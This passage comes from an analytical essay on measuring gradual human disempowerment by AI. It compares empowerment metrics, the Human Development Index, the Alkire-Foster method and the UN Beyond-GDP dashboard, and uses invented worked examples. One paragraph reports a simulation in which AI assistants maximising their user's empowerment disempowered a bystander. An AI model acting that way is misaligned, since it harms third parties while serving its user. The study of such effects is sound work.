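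The difference matters for institutions that offer people more choices than they can handle. Suppose a woman choosing a pension is eleven times as likely to pick the plan she wants as any particular other plan. With ten plans, she gets it 55 per cent of the time, and her power is 1.6 bits. With 100 plans, she gets it 10 per cent of the time, and her power falls to 0, while her empowerment doubles from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. On Heitzig and Potham's formula, ten is about the best number for her. An earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), points out that an AI system built to increase human power would have a reason to label its buttons properly.

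Because the metric covers goals that people *might* have, it does not rise when they stop wanting what they cannot get, which is an advantage over satisfaction reports. However, it depends heavily on the list of goals. If an analyst divided "listen to music" into fifty goals, one for each radio station, and left "change the council's decision" as one, a person could lose all influence over the council with hardly any effect on her score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The analyst then no longer chooses the goals, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

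### Influence that people have only together

Neither measure works well for a large institution if researchers calculate it one person at a time. In an election between two candidates with millions of evenly split voters, one woman's vote hardly changes the odds, so her chance of getting the result she wants is about a half, whichever candidate she prefers. Her power is log₂ (½² + ½²) = −1. If officials threw the ballots away and tossed a coin, her power would also be −1. Researchers therefore could not detect the change by adding up every voter's score.

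The loss appears only in a calculation that treats the voters as a group. Together, the voters can elect either candidate for certain, which gives them log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. After the switch to coin tosses, they have −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that power could be defined for groups in this way. The coalition model starts from groups, so it is better suited to elections and committees. But a coalition that could decide something in principle may be unable to organise. For example, if each voter got political news from a different chatbot, they might never find out that they agreed.

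Measuring only one person's influence can also hide losses to others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated AI assistants that maximised their user's empowerment, and found 106 layouts of the environment in which this disempowered a bystander. Having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also made the user less successful. An institution could likewise give each of its clients an excellent assistant while the people who deal with those clients lost influence.

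### Data and applications

The coalition metrics need the least data. Laws, charters and minutes usually record who sits on a body, how many votes it needs and who may add items to the agenda. Informal influence is harder to document, and many important changes, such as a shift in what people read, involve no vote. According to RAND's interview, the institute is working on "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how a new AI model would affect human decision-making. These were still in development as of June 2026.

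To calculate empowerment, researchers must know what would have happened if people had acted differently. Salge and colleagues explain that records of actions and outcomes are enough only if nothing else caused both and the outcomes did not influence the actions. For example, towns where residents write more letters to the council may get better parks because of the letters, or because richer towns have more of both. The applications Salge and colleagues describe are mostly simulations, such as mazes and pole balancing, along with a basic demonstration on a robot dog.

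The human-power metric also requires a model of how the institution responds, a model of how people would pursue each goal, and the list of goals. Nobody yet has a model of a government good enough for this calculation. Heitzig and Potham calculate the metric for small invented situations and leave large-scale estimates and tests with real people to later work.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something more practical, which an office could calculate from its own records. It requires two rates. P is how often people get what they were trying to get, and q is how often they would get it by chance, if what they wanted made no difference. From these comes a minimum for how much the results depend on what people want:

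P log₂ (P/q) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Suppose people who complain to a housing office each want a repair, a refund, an apology or a move. The four requests are equally common, and every complaint ends in exactly one of these results, so q is 25 per cent. If 70 per cent of people get what they wanted, the formula gives 0.64 bits out of a possible 2. If an automated system took over and only 25 per cent got what they wanted, the formula would give 0, even if the system replied faster and more politely.

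The office would have to look at P as well as the final figure. If the system gave everyone one of the three things they had *not* asked for, the formula would still give 0.42 bits, because the results would depend on what people wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point with a device wired so that every goal produces the wrong outcome. They have tested their measures only in simulations. In 1,000 random environments, empowerment and a score based on human power ranked situations only moderately alike (rank correlation 0.58), even though every outcome in those environments was something a person might want.

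The housing office would also need to know what each person wanted, and the complaint form is a poor guide to that. Tenants who have learnt that nobody gets a refund may ask for an apology instead. More of them would then get what they asked for, and the office's score could rise even though it had become no more responsive. Interviewers could ask a sample of tenants, including people who never complained, what they would have requested if they had thought they could get it.

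## Combining the measures and testing them on a slow decline

A government could measure tenants' chances of getting the repairs they ask for, the population's average grip strength and the hours people spend together. These measures have different units and may move in different directions during a slow decline. The government could publish them side by side, as a dashboard, or combine them into a single number, an index.

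*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, describes the drawbacks of both dashboards and indices. When one indicator on a dashboard improves and another gets worse, readers cannot tell whether the country is better off overall. An index shows whether it is, but only because someone has already decided how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another.

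### The Human Development Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, the years of schooling children can expect, the years of schooling adults have had, and national income per person. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the levels at which a country scores 0 and 1 on each measure.

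| | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected schooling | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

Between these levels,

score = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For income, UNDP uses logarithms, because an extra dollar does less for the rich. Doubling income from $5,000 to $10,000 therefore adds as much (about 0.105) as doubling it from $20,000 to $40,000. UNDP averages the two schooling scores and then takes the geometric mean of the three results:

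HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Benin scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income in 2023. The geometric mean of these scores gives an HDI of 0.515, while an ordinary average would give 0.525. The geometric mean is lower when the scores are uneven, so a country cannot easily make up for poor schooling with a high income.

Adaptation does not affect these statistics, but the index measures years of schooling rather than what pupils can do afterwards, and it does not measure whether people have company or influence. It also does not count income above a maximum, which nine countries exceeded in 2023.

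UNDP also publishes a version of the Human Development Index that lowers a country's score when health, schooling and income are unequally distributed. It still doesn't show whether the same people are sick, unschooled and poor, because the figures for each come from different sources.

### The Alkire-Foster method

Alkire and the economist James Foster published a method in 2011 that does count overlapping losses. It requires data on every dimension for the same people. The researcher sets a threshold in each dimension, such as five hours a week with other people, and anyone below it counts as deprived in that dimension. A person's score is the sum of the weights of the dimensions in which they are deprived, and anyone whose score reaches the poverty cutoff counts as poor.

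Take four invented people and four equally weighted dimensions: income, health, company and influence. The cutoff is two dimensions, or 0.5.

| | Deprived in | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | nothing | 0 | no |
| Bruno | health | 0.25 | no |
| Clara | income, health | 0.50 | yes |
| Dev | income, health, company | 0.75 | yes |

Half of the people are poor, and their average deprivation is (0.50 + 0.75) / 2, or 62.5 per cent. The index is the product of the two:

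index = 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125

If Dev lost his influence too, half of the people would still be poor, but the index would rise to 0.375. A count of poor people would not show this change. The index also reflects differences that a dashboard does not. If Asha were in poor health and Dev were well, a dashboard would show the same totals as before, with three people in poor health, two short of money and one short of company. The index would be 0.25, because nobody would have three deprivations.

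UNDP uses the method for its Multidimensional Poverty Index, which covers nutrition, child deaths, schooling and living conditions such as electricity and clean water. The number of people poor by this measure has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026).

The cutoff stops Bruno's single deprivation from counting. This makes sense for poverty, since one low score may reflect bad luck or taste, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure meant to detect the milder form of gradual disempowerment. If all four people had plenty of money, health and company but no influence, each would score 0.25, nobody would count as poor, and the index would be 0. The thresholds within each dimension can also hide a decline. With the threshold for company at five hours a week, a man whose time with other people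 falls from thirty hours to six is never counted as deprived.

### Weights

Giving influence more weight would solve the problem of the cutoff, but the weights can then determine whether things seem to be getting better or worse, for example if the same four people are richer and healthier ten years later but have all lost their influence.

| | Deprived at the start | Deprived ten years later |
|---|---|---|
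| Asha | nothing | influence |
| Bruno | health | influence |
| Clara | income, health | influence |
| Dev | income, health, company | company, influence |
| Index with equal weights | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| Index if influence counts for half | 0.125 | 0.542 |

With equal weights, the index falls by 60 per cent, so poverty seems to have eased. If influence has a weight of one half and the other three dimensions have a sixth each, the index more than quadruples. Under these weights, Clara's two original deprivations add up to only a third, so only Dev is poor at the start. Everybody is poor at the end because losing influence is enough to make a person poor.

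The UN expert group describes several ways to choose weights and calls equal weights "transparent and easy to communicate, but essentially arbitrary". Two of the more sophisticated methods would be worse for detecting slow decline. One derives the weights from the data, and a common rule gives a deprivation less weight the more people have it, so a loss of influence would count for less as it spread. The other weights each dimension by how strongly it predicts life satisfaction. That would bring adaptation back into the index, because a loss that people had got used to would barely affect their satisfaction and so would get little weight.

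A statistical office that wants an index could use Sen's idea of agreeing on a range of weights, and publish the index at both ends of that range alongside the separate figures.

### The UN's proposed dashboard

The expert group released its report on 7 May 2026 and proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. The group wants governments to set up national versions by 2027. Member states still have to discuss the proposal in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026).

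Most of the indicators concern income, work, health, safety, inequality or the environment. Six come closest to skill, relationships and agency.

| Indicator | Closest to | How it could miss a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Children and young people with basic reading and mathematics | tested skill | leaves out adults |
| People with computer and internet skills | skill | relies on what people say they have done with a device |
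| People lonely for "a lot of the day yesterday" | relationships | can fall as people come to want less company |
| People who say that most people can be trusted | relationships | is an opinion about people in general |
| People satisfied with their last use of public services | agency | can rise if a system refuses requests quickly and politely |
| People with confidence in the civil service | agency | can stay high after officials stop making the decisions |

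Only one indicator clearly tests skill, none counts contact with other people, and none measures whether people's choices change what happens. An indicator of violence by partners concerns relationships, but only whether they are violent.

The group left out what it calls enablers, such as effective governance, because it wanted only outcomes on the dashboard. This is reasonable if influence matters only as a means to good services, but in Sen's view, having a say is itself part of a good life, so it is an outcome too. Adding a measure of citizens' influence would also be difficult in practice, because many of the people the group consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators, and this would be among the most sensitive.

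Two of the work indicators would behave differently if AI displaced workers. The rate of labour underutilization counts people who want a job or more hours, so it can fall when people stop wanting work. The share of young people not in education, employment or training would rise whether or not they mind being out of work.

The group could not agree on an index to accompany the dashboard. One option it considered starts from household income and deducts a penalty where health, for example, falls below a benchmark such as the median. If statisticians recalculated the median every year, a decline shared by all countries would lower the benchmark too, and the index would not penalize any country for it. The group's proposal for inequality avoids this problem by fixing the reference value in a base year.

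The group had to choose a short list that poor countries could also use, and it took almost half of the indicators from the UN's existing development goals so that governments could start at once. Even so, only 18 per cent of countries have data on satisfaction with public services. The group also expects AI to affect every part of its framework and wants a standing body of experts to revise the indicators. A measure of influence could therefore be added later, although, according to Xinhua, UNDP's newest indices are about nature and environmental hazards.

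### UNDP on agency and AI

UNDP's 2025 annual report, *A matter of choice*, is about AI and puts agency at its centre. It defines agency much as Sen does, and argues that handing a decision to a machine need not reduce it. Few people want to work out the chance of rain from raw weather data, and a forecast leaves them better able to plan their day. A weapon that decides irrevocably whether someone is a combatant is at the other extreme, because people who don't know whether carrying a backpack or going out at night will count against them have very little freedom left. UNDP concludes that people should delegate a decision when doing so expands their agency and freedom, not merely because a machine seems able to make it.

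UNDP, however, measured agency by asking people how much freedom of choice and control they *felt* they had over their lives. The survey, described in UNDP's presentation of *A matter of choice*, covered about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In countries with a very high HDI, about 45 per cent of people rated their control at 8 or more out of 10, but 32 per cent expected to do so in five years, as AI becomes part of daily life. People in other countries expected little change.

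These answers about the future are predictions, and UNDP could check them by repeating the survey in 2030. If 45 per cent still felt in control, the pessimists might have been wrong, or people might have got used to having less control.

UNDP's report also contains six indices, and none of them measures agency in general. The closest is the Gender Inequality Index, which includes women's and men's shares of seats in parliament, but those shares could become equal while parliament lost its power.

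### Fifteen years in an invented country

The table gives invented figures for a hypothetical rich country that brings AI into its offices, schools and homes over fifteen years. The skill test uses the same questions each time, and people take it under supervision without AI. For the last row, auditors sample decisions by public bodies and check whether a person could have changed each one.

| | Year 0 | Year 15 | Apparent trend |
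|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $40,000 | $60,000 | better |
| Expected schooling | 16 years | 17 years | better |
| Average schooling of adults | 12 years | 13 years | better |
| Life expectancy | 80 years | 83 years | better |
| Human Development Index | 0.890 | 0.947 | better |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | no change |
| Lonely for much of yesterday | 15% | 9% | better |
| Adults who pass the unaided skill test | 75% | 58% | worse |
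| Time with other people | 6 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day | worse |
| Public decisions in which people have the last word | 90% | 50% | worse |

In year 15 the country scores 0.969 for health, 0.906 for education and 0.966 for income. Its HDI, the geometric mean of these scores, is 0.947 and has risen by nearly 0.004 a year. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025 and by about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), so the country would look like a success.

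It would also look good on the UN's dashboard, with higher incomes, less loneliness and probably more years of healthy life. The reading and mathematics results would be the most likely to provide a warning, if schools still tested pupils without AI. Steady life satisfaction would not show whether welfare had declined, since either adaptation or higher incomes could explain it.

If UNDP made the share of decisions in which people have the last word a fourth component of the HDI, with equal weight, the country's score would fall from 0.893 to 0.807, which is hard to overlook. But if that share had fallen only from 90 to 75 per cent, the score would have stayed at 0.893, because the gains in income, schooling and life expectancy would have exactly offset the loss. A dashboard that included this share would show the fall of 15 percentage points.

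### The same figures as good news

Someone who welcomed these changes could describe the country differently. People live three years longer and earn 50% more. They have forgotten how to do long division, as sailors forgot how to use a sextant, but they get the right answer more often than before. They spend less time with other people because AI has taken over dull meetings and queues at the counter. They spend a larger share of their remaining social time with people they like, which is why fewer of them are lonely. They no longer make the final decisions on bus timetables and tax refunds because a system handles these faster and with fewer mistakes. Relying on it leaves them freer to plan their lives, as relying on a weather forecast does.

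Nothing in the table contradicts this account. To tell whether it is true, researchers would need to know whether people can opt out of the system, reverse the change, and do without the system if they have to.

People may have a formal right to opt out of an AI system but be unable to use it in practice. Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of people with similar claims, sending one through the AI system and having the other ask for a human official. If both get an answer within a week and do about equally well, people who use the system are probably choosing it. If the person who asks for an official waits five months, people who use the system may have no practical alternative. The number of people who opt out is a poor guide, since people may stay because the system is good or because leaving it is too difficult.

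One person can't undo some changes by opting out alone. A woman can delete her AI companion, but her neighbours may still be busy on Thursday evenings. An applicant who writes his own letters still competes with applicants who don't. In such cases, a better test is to let a whole street, school or workplace give up the system together and see whether its members want it back.

Reversing a change also usually requires people to act together. A council could practise by handing one kind of decision, such as the allocation of school places, back to its staff for a year. It would record what this cost, how long it took, and whether the staff made their own decisions or copied the system's old ones. If nobody could do the work any more, or the supplier's contract did not allow the trial, the council could not easily take back control even if voters demanded it. Repeating the exercise every few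 years would show whether reversal was getting harder.

Outages show whether people can do without the system. If a benefits office could handle 80 per cent of its urgent claims without AI in year 0 and 20 per cent in year 15, it has become much more dependent. But dependence alone is weak evidence of erosion. Hardly anyone could do without the electricity grid, but few people think it has made them worse off. They can elect governments that regulate the companies running it, and the grid does not decide who gets a disability benefit. People who cannot do without an AI system are in a similar position as long as they can still change how it works. If they cannot change it, their welfare depends on the system continuing to treat them well.

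The answers will probably differ between areas of life. The invented country might be better off because it automated tax refunds but worse off because it automated appeals. Judging each area separately is therefore more useful than judging AI as a whole.

### Attribution to AI

Even a clear decline might have little to do with AI. Americans were spending more time alone, and pupils' reading was getting worse, long before chatbots existed. Researchers could compare regions that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Suppose the share of adults passing the unaided test falls by 17 points in the early regions and by 12 in the late ones. If both had been falling at the same rate before either adopted AI, AI seems to account for 5 of the 17 points.

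That estimate may be too low. People in the late regions read the same news, apply to the same companies and live under the same national government, so AI used elsewhere may have affected them too. If it lowered their pass rate by 4 points, the full effect in the early regions was 9 points. For public services, a government could get better evidence by introducing a system in randomly chosen offices first.

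The cause of a decline matters for choosing a remedy, but a country can take the decline seriously before identifying its cause. If people have lost the final say in nearly half of public decisions, that is a decline whether AI, outsourcing or a new law caused it.

### Baselines

Detecting a slow decline requires early measurements, and the choice of starting year can create or hide a trend. A series on time spent with other people that began in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, would probably show years of improvement even if the long-run trend were downward. An average over several years is a safer baseline than a single year.

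It is already too late to measure some things as they were before AI. About a fifth of the people in UNDP's survey had recently used AI for education, health or work. Slow official statistics make the problem worse. The expert group reports that several of its indicators appear two to four years late. In early 2026, the newest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

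Researchers should fix the method of measurement as well as the starting value. The expert group does this for one of its poverty indicators by using a poverty line fixed at a baseline. A statistical office could likewise decide now which reading questions, kinds of public decision and definition of "with other people" it will still use in fifteen years.

### Indicators that become targets

The expert group wants governments to use its indicators in budgets and to answer for the results. Officials would then have a reason to care about the figures, but also to improve them in ways that help nobody. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good one when people are under pressure to meet a target for it.

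Suppose a ministry promises that people will have the last word in 90 per cent of its decisions. It could meet the target by hiring one official to approve 450 of the system's decisions a day, at about one a minute. A health service judged on loneliness could give every lonely patient a chatbot, and a school judged on an unaided test could teach little beyond what the test covers. Each figure would improve, but people might have no more influence, company or general skill than before.

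Pairing measures makes this harder, because the ministry would also have to catch planted mistakes, and the health service would have to report hours spent with other people. Governments could also leave some measures out of their targets and let an independent body collect them. The expert group similarly asks universities and civil society to analyse areas where governments may have a conflict of interest.

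### Thresholds fixed in advance

People who warn of slow decline can make their claim impossible to refute. If satisfaction falls, they can call that the decline. If it stays the same, they can say people have adapted, and if it rises, they can say comfort is hiding the loss. A sceptic could fairly ask them what evidence would count against the claim.

A long list of indicators makes the problem worse, because something on it will nearly always be falling. If each of 31 indicators has a 5 per cent chance of showing a fall by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

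1 − 0.95³¹ = 0.80

With only three indicators, chosen in advance, and a rule that at least two must fall, the chance is 0.7 per cent.

People who expect a decline could therefore publish their measures, thresholds and deadline before the data come in. For the invented country, they might choose the thresholds in the table below. The last column assumes that each measure falls by the same amount every year.

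| | Fall that would count | Year the country reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who pass the unaided skill test | 5 points | 5 |
| Time with other people | 30 minutes a day | 5 |
| Decisions in which people have the last word | 10 points | 4 |

Supporters of the claim could say that it fails for this country if fewer than two measures have crossed their thresholds by year ten. In the scenario, all three cross by year five, when satisfaction has not moved and the HDI is still rising. If the pass rate fell by only 2 points in ten years and people spent as much time together as before, the claim would be wrong, and its supporters could not defend it by pointing to another indicator that had fallen.

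The thresholds have to be large enough for the surveys to detect changes of that size. If 2,000 randomly chosen people take the skill test each time, chance alone will rarely move the difference between two pass rates by more than 3 points, so a 5-point threshold is realistic, but it would not be with only 200 people.

Crossing the thresholds would show that skill, company or influence had declined, but not that the decline was harmful. People who expect the changes to be benign should therefore also commit to tests in advance. They might agree that they are wrong about a public service if people who refuse its AI system wait more than twice as long as those who accept it, or if staff cannot take decision-making back from the system within a year. Both sides would have to agree on these tests early, before a five-month wait for a human official came to seem normal.
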